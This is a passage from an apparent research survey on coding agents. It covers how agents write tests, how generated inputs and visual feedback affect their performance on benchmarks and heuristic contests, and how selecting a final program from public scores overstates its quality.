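GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 tasks and still solved nearly as many tasks as the best model, while the three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest. This is weak evidence about whether tests help, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks does not give much stronger evidence. Averaged over all six models, agents ran their new test files 4.8 times on tasks they solved and 6.5 times on tasks they failed, most likely because agents test more when a task is hard.

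The contents of the files reflect the oracle problem. More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value, and only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked for an expected error. To write an exact assertion, an agent has to know the right answer in advance, and a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair. With a print statement, the agent can look at the value first and then decide whether it makes sense. Across the five models with enough files to analyse, prints outnumbered assertions five to one. Much of what looks like testing in these runs was therefore closer to inspecting the program.

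Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had room to write more tests, to create at least one new test file per task. They told Kimi and DeepSeek not to create any, and removed the advice about edge cases. With the new prompts, GPT-5.2 started writing test files on 93.2% of tasks and Gemini on 36.8%, while Kimi stopped on 68.0% and DeepSeek on 74.6%.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens | Output tokens |
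|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine what a run costs. Token use changed substantially for every model except Gemini. When told not to write test files, Kimi read half as much text and solved 13 fewer of the 500 tasks, though it still wrote test files on 151 of them.

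None of the changes in solved tasks was statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped. Kimi's interval extends to −6.4 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of 32 tasks out of 500. About a fifth of Kimi's tasks had a different outcome under the new prompt, in one direction or the other. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 2,300 pairs of runs, instead of 500, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 2.6 points.

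Individual outcomes also changed for GPT-5.2, although its total did not. With the new prompt, it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these outcomes would change even if the same prompt were run twice, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per task, so they can't say how many. Kimi's results suggest that many would, since outcomes changed on 16% of the tasks where it wrote test files both times, compared with 21% of the tasks where it stopped writing them.

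The most suggestive evidence that tests help comes from DeepSeek. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. On the remaining tasks, it lost 8 and gained 20. Part of this pattern is probably an artefact, because in the original runs DeepSeek wrote test files more often on tasks it solved (92.3%) than on tasks it failed (82.5%). Selecting runs with test files therefore favours runs that succeeded, some of them by luck, and a second attempt at those tasks would tend to go worse under any prompt.

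The experiment measured the value of saving tests in new files, not of testing in general. An agent without new test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code at the command line, and Chen and colleagues counted neither. GPT-5.2 may have tested a great deal in these ways. Some of the original and new runs also used different versions of the harness or reached the model through a different provider.

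Tests that people have already written may be more useful, because they include the expected results. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces TestPrune, a tool for finding the relevant ones. A large project can have thousands of tests, too many for a model to read. TestPrune asks a language model which functions the bug probably involves, runs candidate tests to see which lines of those functions they execute, and keeps a small set that covers as many of the lines as possible. On average, this cuts the test suite by a factor of more than 1,000.

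With these tests, two agent systems solved 8.0% to 9.4% more tasks in relative terms, so an agent that had solved 50% would now solve 54% or 55%. The average cost per task fell by 8% to 23%. These results are only loosely comparable with the prompt experiment, since TestPrune also points the agent to the right part of the code. But they fit the idea that agents gain more from tests when someone has already decided what the program should do.

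### Grading the tests themselves

A benchmark can also make test writing the task. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this with 90 tasks in real open-source projects. The agent gets a description of some behaviour that needs tests and a script for running them. It has to find the relevant code, write the tests and submit a list of the tests it added. A submission passes only if it meets three conditions:

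- a language model acting as judge confirms that the list describes the tests accurately;
- the tests pass on the working code and fail when the graders replace the relevant code with a stub that does nothing;
- the judge confirms that the tests cover every situation on a checklist written by experts.

The second condition, called a mutation check, catches tests that run the code without properly checking what it does. One task concerned paperless-ngx, a document manager that can process incoming email according to rules. The graders replaced the function that applies a rule with one that does nothing and returns zero. GPT-5.4 had tested a mailbox with two messages, both already marked as read, and asserted that the function returned zero, made no changes and left both messages in place. The broken function behaved the same way, so the test passed when it should have failed. The experts'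 solution tested cases where the function has to change something, such as a mailbox that should shrink from three messages to one.

Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents' tests covered a lot of code, but had assertions too weak to distinguish working code from broken code. Agents mostly tested what a function should do and rarely what it should leave unchanged. The stronger models wrote fewer but better-targeted tests than the weaker ones.

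The highest pass rate was 44.4%, for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and the lowest was 18.6%, for MiniMax M2.5 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 scored lower in mini-SWE-agent (40.0%) than in Codex, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in mini-SWE-agent (43.3%) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (38.5%). With three runs on each of 90 tasks, gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

These tasks avoid most of the oracle problem because the code under test already works. An agent that doesn't know what a function should return can run it, read the value and put it into an assertion. That shortcut fails when the agent is fixing a bug, since the current output may be wrong. The mutation check is also fairly easy to pass, because a function that does nothing is much easier to catch than one with a subtle fault. A good result on SWE Atlas therefore shows that an agent can write tests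 that protect working code. It doesn't show whether the same agent would use tests well to improve its own program, which only an experiment like Chen and Peng's can address.

### Generated inputs as a guide for search

On score-based problems, generated inputs can help compare programs as well as reveal faults. A harness can run every candidate program on the same generated cases and use the total scores to decide which programs to develop further. A search over thousands of programs needs scores like these because no contest would grade that many submissions.

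Veličković and colleagues did this in 2024 for AtCoder's contest 039, after it had ended. The problem gives the positions of mackerel and sardines on a map and asks for a fishing net, a closed shape with horizontal and vertical edges, that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The researchers themselves wrote the main program, which divided the map into square cells and built the net one cell at a time. A short function scored the available cells to choose the next one, and a system called FunSearch improved that function. FunSearch repeatedly shows a language model, here Gemini 1.5 Flash, some of the best versions so far, prompts it for a better one and measures the result.

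The researchers tested each version on 150 maps, which they generated by following the rule in the problem statement. The best function scored 541,173. The researchers suspected that some of its features suited those 150 maps specifically, so they generated 1,500 new ones. Scaled to 150 maps, the result was about 528,300, with a 95% interval from about 517,900 to 538,700. That would have placed the program between 9th and 17th in the contest.

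The score on the original 150 maps lies above that whole interval, so it was probably too high because the search had used those maps. The true gap may be larger than measured, because before the second measurement the researchers made the program faster and let it try four cell sizes on each map and keep the best net. Both changes should have raised its score.

The number of cases also seems to affect what kind of program the search finds. On the 2015 Hash Code round, which had a single input that every team could see, the search produced a formula with many finely tuned constants, including a penalty for any server that took up more than 125 slots. Such tuning is legitimate when the visible input is also the one used for scoring. On the fishing problem, which had 150 maps, the search found rules that make sense on any map, such as looking at the fish in a wide area around a cell and preferring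 cells that touch the existing net.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used generated cases to train the model itself. They continued training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single contest problem. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 programs, building on promising ones from earlier steps. Each program's reward was its score on cases from the contest's public generator, or zero if it gave an invalid answer or exceeded the time or memory limit. The training made the model more likely to write programs like those with the highest rewards. A run cost about $500.

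The researchers submitted the best program for each problem to AtCoder's judge, which scored it on the official cases. On contest 039, the program scored 567,062 points, just ahead of the human winner's 566,997. The researchers had given the model a starting program by ALE-Agent that would already have placed fifth. On contest 058, a production-planning problem, the model had no starting program, and its best program scored 848,414,228. The best human entrant scored 847,674,723, and a later version of ALE-Agent, which had won the real contest, scored 848,373,282.

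In both projects, people set up the generated cases and the harness ran them, so the models never had to decide what to test or judge whether a case was worth running. The results reflect how well a model and a search method can use many graded cases. SWE Atlas measures a different ability.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a comparison that helps separate the effect of the generated cases from the effect of how the search used them. They had the same model write 25,600 programs, as many as the full method wrote, independently and without further training, and kept the best one. It scored 554,171 on contest 039, enough for fourth place. On contest 058 it scored 772,429,752, well below the fifth-placed human's 845,324,831. The full method added training and the reuse of earlier programs, and the contest results don't show which mattered more. The researchers tested the two separately on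 another task, speeding up code for a graphics chip. The best program there took 1,203 microseconds with the full method, 2,061 without the training and 5,274 without the reuse.

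## Looking at a picture of the output

Scores on many maps show which of two programs is better, but not where the worse one goes wrong. An agent may be able to find the fault by looking at a drawing of that program's output on a single map.

On ahc006, the food-delivery problem, the visualiser uses the map and the program's output to draw the route as a line. If the harness passes the image to the model, the model has to identify what looks wrong, work out which part of the program caused it, and change that part.

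Suppose the drawing shows a route running east through the middle of the map, with one long spike to the north. The courier goes from (300, 400) up to a restaurant at (400, 700), back down to the customer at (450, 400), and on to (500, 400). These three legs add up to 800, while the direct trip from the first point to the last is 200, so this order adds 600 to the route. The spike suggests that the program never changes its choice of orders after building a route. The model could add a step that swaps a chosen order for an unused one. If the replacement adds 100, a route of 5,850 shrinks to 5,350, and the score for the map rises from 14,599 to 15,748.

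The model may overlook the spike or draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it may conclude that the program should spend longer rearranging its stops, but no rearrangement removes the spike while that restaurant stays on the list.

*Coding with Eyes* (2026) tested visual feedback separately for finding and for fixing faults in programs with graphical interfaces. With text feedback alone, its system solved 24.79% of tasks. Adding an agent that looked for faults by operating and viewing the interface raised this to 27.64%. The model that made the repairs already had a description of the fault in words, and also showing it a screenshot raised the figure only to 28.29%.

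### Stills, animations and interactive pages

A still image shows one state, which is usually enough on ahc006, where only the last printed route counts. An animation also shows how the state changes, which matters more when a program prints a series of moves. For example, a robot may reach the right place after wasting half its moves, and a picture of its final position would not show the wasted moves.

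Models often look at an animation as a set of stills. In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents videos of 124 animated web pages and had them write code to reproduce each page. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, often cut the video into frames and tiled them onto contact sheets, for example, nine to an image. It could already open the frames at full size, and when Zhang and colleagues told it to look at each one that way as well, its scores for the pages' appearance rose by between 7.3% and 22.0% in relative terms, and its scores for their motion by between 11.6% and 15.6%.

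An interactive page lets the agent choose what to look at. With ALE-Bench's web visualiser, the agent does this by operating a browser to load an input and an output, move through the animation and take screenshots. Each step takes time and can go wrong.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for engineering software, measured how much agents' scores change when they are given a picture instead of having to open it through an interface. The agents used a mouse and keyboard to build models from technical drawings. In one condition, they had to find and open the drawing themselves, and in the other, it came with the task message. On 60 tasks, putting the drawing in the message raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 15.0 to 31.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 3.3 to 10.0 and Kimi K3's from 6.7 to 10.0. With the drawing in the message, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15 tasks that it had failed in the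 other condition, and failed five that it had solved there. A test run that returns a still image likewise saves the agent from having to find and open the picture.

### What a picture adds to the text

A visualiser generates its picture from only the input and the program's output. An agent that already has both as text therefore learns nothing new about the run from the picture, except what the rules in the visualiser's code add.

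Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Let Z be something the agent wants to know, such as which part of its program is at fault. Then

I(Z; v(x, y)) ≤ I(Z; x, y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A drawing usually loses information. If a drawing of an ahc006 map is 512 pixels wide, each pixel covers more than one and a half units, so nobody could read the exact coordinates off it.

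When a program prints moves, the visualiser applies the rules to work out the position after each one, so an agent that has misread a rule may notice that the position isn't what it expected. This advantage should be small on ALE-Bench, because the problem statement gives the rules and the scorer applies them. Imajuku and colleagues note that the agent can also read the source code of the program that draws the stills.

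Any other gain must come from making the same facts easier to find. An ahc006 map contains 4,000 coordinates, and the spike in the example involves only four points of the route. A person would see it at once in a drawing but could easily miss it in the numbers. Whether the drawing also helps a model find it depends on how well the model interprets images.

Some models may answer some questions more easily from text than from a picture. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, 2026), an agent redrew 200 images as SVG, a text format that lists shapes, colours and coordinates. The agent then answered a question about each image three times, starting afresh each time. It answered 74.0% correctly from the original image, 69.0% from the SVG code and 65.0% from the picture that the code produces. The agent did slightly worse with that picture than with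 the code, even though the picture contains nothing that is missing from the code. The gap is only eight questions, so it may be due to chance. In one case, the agent correctly counted four buttons from the code but saw only three in the original photograph.

Making a picture easier to inspect can also help, even though it adds no information. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness that lets a model enlarge any part of an image and read the exact colour of a pixel. On 39 puzzles about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly in the benchmark's own minimal harness and 63.2% in VISTA.

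### Experiments that switch the picture on and off

The largest gain from pictures in a coding benchmark is in *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Its 333 tasks come from tutorials for Godot, a free program for building video games. In a typical task, the agent has to add a walking animation or a small map to an existing game, and automatic tests check the result. All the agents could run Godot from the command line. Some also got a tool that returned a screenshot of the Godot editor, instructions for recording a video of the running game, or both.

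| Model | Neither | Screenshots | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% | not tested | not tested | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | not tested | not tested | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9% | 37.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | not tested | not tested | 34.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 16.5% |

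GPT-5.4 solved about 36 more tasks with both tools, too many to be due to chance. Much of the rest of the table shows differences of three or four points, which could easily be due to chance with this number of tasks. The table shows each model in its maker's own harness. In OpenHands, having both tools changed the scores of five models by between −1.5 and +2.1 points.

All three models tested with the tools separately did best with video alone. A video shows motion and the player's view, neither of which appears in the editor screenshot. Adding screenshots to the video may have distracted the agents or used up their effort, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

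Seeing the game accounts for only part of GPT-5.4's gain. The instructions for recording a video also encouraged agents to run their game and check it. With both tools, GPT-5.4 cost up to 3.3 times as much as without them, and some of the extra money presumably paid for further revisions. No group of agents received the same facts about the running game as text, although the benchmark's tests show that this is possible, since they can check, for example, which animation is playing at each frame.

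Agents also sometimes misunderstood the images they saw. Chi and colleagues found that agents often chose the wrong picture from a sheet of animation frames, such as a walking figure when the task called for an attacking one.

Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller effect on AgentDrawBench, a set of 200 drawing tasks. GPT-6 Astra wrote JavaScript programs that drew on a canvas, and could revise each drawing over several turns. In the blind condition, its only feedback was whether the code had run. In the other, it also saw the canvas after each turn. A second model then checked each picture against a list of requirements, such as the number of objects, their positions and any text. The drawings met 83.0% of the requirements in the blind condition and 85.6% when the model could see the canvas.

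A gain of 2.6 points is surprisingly small for a task whose product is a picture. Part of the reason is probably that the checklist covers positions, counts and wording, which are explicit in the code that draws the picture, so a strong model can check them there. The gain might be larger on a measure of how convincing a drawing looks. Allowing more revision, with four times the token budget, raised the share of requirements met only from 85.6% to 86.8%, and a judge comparing the longer and shorter runs preferred the longer ones about half the time.

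Gao and colleagues tested an image-reading tool that let command-line agents view pictures of the engineering models they were building. The test used 60 tasks with a technical drawing and 60 without.

| Model | Drawing supplied | Tool off | Tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 48.1 | 41.5 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Yes | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 |
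| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 33.3 | 36.6 | +3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 41.7 | 36.7 | −5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | No | 31.5 | 26.5 | −5.0 |

The tool raised both of Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores and lowered both of Kimi K3's. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tool's value depends on how each model uses the images, and that a picture can prompt unnecessary revisions. That is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. On the tasks with a drawing, Kimi K3 solved two tasks that it had failed without the tool and failed five that it had solved. If the tool made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 45% of such experiments.

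The same benchmark has stronger evidence that models differ in how much visual detail they need. On 100 tasks with a graphical interface, Gao and colleagues compared full-size screenshots with ones scaled to 60% of the width and height. With the full-size screenshots, Kimi K3 solved 11 tasks that it failed with the smaller ones, and lost none. GPT-5.6 Sol gained ten tasks and lost ten. A visualiser with fine lines or small labels could therefore help one model and be nearly useless to another.

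AnimWeb-Bench comes closest to testing a visualiser of the agent's own output. Zhang and colleagues first told Codex to inspect the frames of the reference video, then gave it a tool to record the page it had built so that it could compare the two. With the tool, motion scores rose by a further 4.0% to 7.0%, while appearance scores changed by between −0.3% and +2.5%. This pattern makes sense because motion errors are hard to spot in code.

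But Zhang and colleagues tested the recording tool only in combination with the instruction about frames. An agent that looks only at contact sheets might benefit less from the tool, because it could miss the same details in a recording of its own page, or more, if the recording prompted it to look at the original more carefully. The 4.0% to 7.0% result is the tool's effect on an agent that already inspects frames closely, including any benefit from the extra revisions. They also wrote the instruction after studying Codex's mistakes on this same benchmark, so they present both settings as a diagnosis of what held Codex back rather than as a tuned method.

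Counting how often agents look at pictures is much less informative. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 140 complete games in Godot and counted how often three of the models inspected the rendered screen.

| Model | Screen inspections | Per task | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2,998 | 21.4 | 30.65% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1,952 | 13.9 | 41.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 268 | 1.9 | 39.49% |

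Kimi-K2.6 looked at the screen about 11 times as often as GPT-5.5 and scored almost nine points lower. It may have needed to look more often because its first drafts were worse. In one strategy game, inspecting the screen did help it find and correct misaligned units and missing selection highlights. Measuring how much the tool helped overall would require runs without it, because the counts only measure how often agents used it.

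### Comparing a picture with text

Most of these experiments compare an agent that sees a picture of the output with one that doesn't, so the first agent often has more information. A fairer comparison gives the second agent the same information as text.

*ScienceArena* (2026) tested 12 model set-ups on 12 science olympiad questions that depended on an image, with four attempts under each condition. The models scored 72.75% with the image, 71.73% with an accurate written description in its place, and 49.85% with neither. The description therefore provided nearly all of the 23-point gain that the image did. The one-point difference between the image and the description has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +3.3. In chemistry, the image kept an advantage of about five points over the description, perhaps because molecular structures are hard to describe in words.

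Han and colleagues made the same comparison on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to discover the rules by playing. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which a harness can present as an image or as rows of numbers. Within the full VISTA harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with either format but needed slightly more actions with text. The text version used 71.9 million tokens per game, compared with 30.7 million for images. One grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as an image.

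The choice between text and images seemed to matter far more in the simple harness supplied by the benchmark's organisers than in the other harness, where it made almost no difference. In the organisers' harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 out of 100 with text, and 47.32 when Han and colleagues gave it the same information as images. The 13.33 is the organisers' published result, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. The long text may also have left the model less room to keep track of the game.

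In VISTA, Han and colleagues also rendered the same games in three dimensions, and the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12. When they added exact colour values for selected pixels to a version that already had images and a zoom tool, the score rose from 94.10 to 99.00. Numbers can therefore complement a picture even when the picture already contains the same information.

Whether a model should get pictures at all also depends on how well it sees. In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested four agent systems on eight survival tasks in Minecraft, pausing the game while the model was thinking. Three systems scored between 15.8 and 21.4 with screenshots alone and between 27.7 and 45.1 with text alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 with screenshots, 38.6 with text, and 55.8 with screenshots plus a short text summary of the player's state. Xie and colleagues infer that Opus found things in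 the screenshots that the text left out, so the two formats didn't carry quite the same information. Each system played each task only once per condition.

Text feedback can also list errors that the model would have to find for itself in a picture. *LiveWorkspace* (2026) had GPT-5.2 repair web pages that were meant to match a target design. When the feedback about the target and current pages also included a list of their differences, the model repaired 46.3% of the discrepancies, up from 11.8%. Each repair round damaged 4.9 previously correct elements per page with this list, compared with 14.6 when the feedback consisted of screenshots. Because the list gives the model part of the diagnosis, the comparison with screenshots doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of pictures.

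### What this means for heuristic contests

No study published in 2026 or earlier appears to have isolated the visualiser's effect on heuristic contest problems. Imajuku and colleagues tried a browser visualiser, but not thoroughly enough to settle whether it helps. Any estimate of its value on ALE-Bench therefore has to rely on evidence from games, engineering models and web pages.

That evidence suggests that pictures are most useful for finding faults in layout, motion and overall shape. The fishing problem from contest 039 seems well suited to them. A drawing would show at once that a net has taken in a dense patch of sardines or missed a large shoal of mackerel, and which way its edge should move. The spike on ahc006 is the same kind of fault.

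Pictures are much less useful for checking exact dimensions. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a hole that should have been clear. That was 37 times the permitted amount, but it is only about the size of a cube with 1.5-millimetre sides, which is easy to miss in a picture of an assembly 131 millimetres long. Another task asked for a brick wall made of 100 separate pieces, and a wall made as a single piece can look exactly the same.

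A picture also cannot replace the score for comparing two similar programs. Routes of length 5,850 and 5,750 would look about equally good in a drawing, although the shorter one earns 216 more points. Each picture shows only one map, but an agent could use the scores to find the maps where its program does worst, and then draw only those.

A text summary could expose many of the same faults. On ahc006, a short script could take each of the 50 chosen orders in turn, remove its restaurant and customer from the route, and print how much shorter the route becomes. The order that causes the spike would appear near the top of the list, with a saving of 600. A capable agent could write this script itself, so the visualiser may add little for an agent that already analyses its output this way.

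A fair test on ahc006 would give every agent the same time, money and number of test runs. One group would get only the printed route and the scores, a second would also get the drawing, and a third would get the list of savings instead of the drawing. The difference in score between the first two groups would be the tool gain. If the list helped as much as the drawing, the gain would come from having the facts in a convenient form, and the agent would not need an image. The list has a built-in advantage, because its designer has already guessed what kind of fault to look for. A drawing can also reveal a fault that nobody expected, if the model detects it.

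## Repeated revision and the choice of one final program

An agent that revises its program for four hours can end up with hundreds of versions. ALE-Bench grades only one of them, so the score depends partly on how well the agent judges which version is best.

Suppose an agent working on ahc006, the food-delivery problem, has three strong versions of its program to choose from. Version 61 scores 1,012,000 points on the 50 public maps and version 74 scores 1,015,000. Version 88 scores 1,016,000 but has taken up to 1.97 of the 2 seconds allowed, and a single timeout on the hidden maps would reduce its total to zero. Version 74's lead over version 61 is only 0.3% and might not hold on other maps. The agent would have made similar choices throughout the run, each time it decided which version to revise and what to change. According to Sakana AI, its ALE-Agent sometimes kept working on parts of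 the code that had little effect on the score.

### Submission rules

How much this judgement matters depends on how many graded submissions the benchmark allows.

| Rule | Example | What counts | What the agent has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission | ALE-Bench | The score of that program | Which version will do best on unseen cases |
| Many submissions, best kept | AtCoder's short contests | The highest hidden score | Whether another attempt is worth the time |
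| A few scored attempts, then a final delivery | GameAtlas | The files left at the end | When to use an attempt, and which version to leave |

If the best of several submissions counts, the agent can submit both version 74 and version 88 and lose nothing if one times out. The result measures the best program the agent wrote, whether or not the agent could have identified it. In the ARBITER experiment, Qwen's revisions without feedback averaged 52.7 points under this rule (Best@8) and 29.7 with one submission (Best@1). *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) calls choosing by the hidden test score "oracle selection" and choosing by the agent's own validation score "self-selection".

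*GameAtlas* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the third rule for 91 game-development tasks, such as finding the camera position from which a picture of a room was taken. On most tasks, an agent can submit its work for scoring by the hidden tests up to five times, with feedback after each attempt. It can also freely inspect and revise its work between attempts. When it stops, the same tests score the files it leaves behind. The scores below, for five of the 17 models, are out of 100 and averaged over three runs.

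| Model | First submission | Final files | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.95 | 69.10 | 13.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.48 | 68.17 | 13.69 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.25 | 63.87 | 3.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.51 | 49.82 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.68 | 45.38 | 20.70 |

Gemini 4 Argon ranked first among the 17 models at the first submission but third at the end, so a benchmark that stopped at the first submission would have ranked the models differently.

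The gain combines the effects of hidden-test feedback, further work without feedback, and the choice of which files to leave. It also depends on when an agent first submits. The typical agent had made 74 tool calls by then, out of about 135 in the whole task, so the first score is not a one-shot result. An agent that submits a rough draft early to get feedback will show a larger gain than one that polishes its work first, even if both finish at the same level.

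The agents almost always kept their best version. Sun and colleagues examined 418 runs in which three of the models used all five attempts. In 80 of them, the fifth attempt scored more than a point below an earlier one, and in 79 of those 80 the final files matched or beat the earlier peak. In a separate run, GPT-6.1 Sol saved a 3D model of a cabinet that had scored 89.3, experimented further, and restored the saved version when its fifth attempt scored 80.8. Unlike an agent on ALE-Bench, however, these agents already knew each attempt's score on the final tests when they chose which version to keep.

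### ALE-Agent's search

Imajuku and colleagues' ALE-Agent uses a fixed procedure to choose which programs to develop. Its search forms a tree in which each program's children are revised versions of it.

1. The model reads the problem and writes several initial programs.
2. The harness runs each program on the same 50 local cases. It ranks programs by the share of cases accepted and by their score.
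3. It takes the most promising program that it has not yet expanded and requests 30 children in parallel.
4. For each child, the model sees the parent program, the best program so far and the results of both. It also gets a randomly chosen hint, for example to speed up the code or to try different small changes in simulated annealing. It plans an improvement and then has three turns to implement it. The best of the three versions becomes the child.
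5. The harness returns to step 2 until time runs out.

Each parent gets only one set of children, so the search can't keep returning to the same parent. Requesting 30 children at once also saves time, because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. Testing a run's 1,000 or so programs at roughly ten seconds each would take nearly three hours.

Imajuku and colleagues tested three versions of the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ten lite problems. The last column shows the cost per problem divided by the cost per response.

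| Version | Average performance | Cost per problem | Model responses per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: one line of revisions, no hints | 1,167 | $7.64 | about 67 |
| With hints and three-turn refinement | 1,264 | $11.12 | about 82 |
| With 30 children per program as well | 1,879 | $100.33 | about 890 |

Each version was run only once, so the average gain of 97 points with hints and three-turn refinement could easily be due to chance. Performance rose on six problems and fell on four, with changes ranging from −449 to +608 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about −145 to +339.

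The wide search raised performance on all ten problems, by 616 points on average, with an interval from about 280 to 950. It helped more on short contests (837 points) than on long ones (395). But it cost nine times as much and left out the summary of earlier attempts that the other versions gave the model. No run used $100 for a single line of revisions, so it is unclear whether width itself caused the gain. The search tree was also shallow, because at three or four responses per child, 890 responses allow only seven to ten rounds of expansion.

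Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, compared ways of spending a fixed token budget. On all 40 ALE-Bench problems, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 600,000 tokens per problem (about $4) and submitted the program with the best public result. One method wrote about 96 separate programs and revised none. Another made repeated fresh starts, revised each program over up to six turns, and tested only 54 programs. The method with revisions scored 1,560, against 1,426 for the method without. It led by 78 points with GPT-5.2 and by only about 25 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the model.

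Starting new attempts from the best program so far, as ALE-Agent does, brought no clear further gain, and it can keep a search stuck on a failing program. On one problem, Xu and colleagues' own method scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In those nine runs, whenever an attempt started from the best program so far, that program had failed every public case.

### Why the best public score is too high

After a search like this, the winning program's public score is usually higher than the score it would average on new cases of the same kind, because it was selected partly for its quality and partly for its luck on the public cases.

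Suppose an agent has k equally good programs, meaning that all would average the same score over a very large number of maps. A program's score on a single map varies around that average with standard deviation s, which is roughly the typical size of the difference. If this variation is independent from map to map, the program's average score over n maps has a standard deviation of s/√n.

The agent keeps the highest of k such averages. Let m(k) be the expected maximum of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the programs' errors are independent of one another, the best public score overstates the program's quality by about

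m(k) × s/√n.

With s = 5% and 50 cases, s/√n is 0.71%, which gives these overstatements:

| Programs | m(k) | With 50 public cases | With 5 public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3% | 7.2% |

If version 88 were the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good programs, its score would fall from 1,016,000 points to about 993,000 on a typical new set of 50 maps.

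The number of cases affects the overstatement much more than the number of programs does. Raising the number of programs from 100 to 1,000 adds half a percentage point, while cutting the number of cases from 50 to five triples the overstatement. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a similar rule for choosing among programs written by a language model. The possible error grows with the square root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of programs and n is the number of validation cases.

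By the same arithmetic, people have an advantage in AtCoder's short contests, where the best hidden score counts. An entrant who submits 20 equally good versions on ahc006's 100 hidden maps gains about 0.9% from luck. An agent on ALE-Bench submits only once, so it doesn't get this gain.

**Shared cases.** All the programs run on the same public maps, so an easy map raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The value of s should therefore include only variation specific to one program, such as lucky random choices or a search method that happens to suit a particular map. Two versions of the same annealing program also tend to do well and badly on the same maps. If their remaining errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for 1,000 programs halves, from 2.3% to 1.1%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses such similarity to explain why machine-learning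 benchmarks show so little overfitting.

**Real differences in quality.** If the programs are equally good, the winner's public score is too high but the agent loses nothing, since any of them would do equally well in the private evaluation. A wrong choice only matters when some programs are better than others. But real differences also make the overstatement smaller, because the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the effect. If the programs' true quality has a standard deviation of t, the overstatement is

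m(k) × (s²/n) / √(t² + s²/n).

For 100 programs with t = 2% and s = 5%, the formula gives the following results.

| Public cases | Winner's public lead over the average program | Its real lead | Overstatement | Loss compared with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

When the agent chooses the program that scores highest on 50 test cases, its choice is nearly as good as the best program it has. With five cases, more than half of the top scorer's apparent lead is luck, but choosing it is still much better than choosing at random.

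### What poor choices cost in practice

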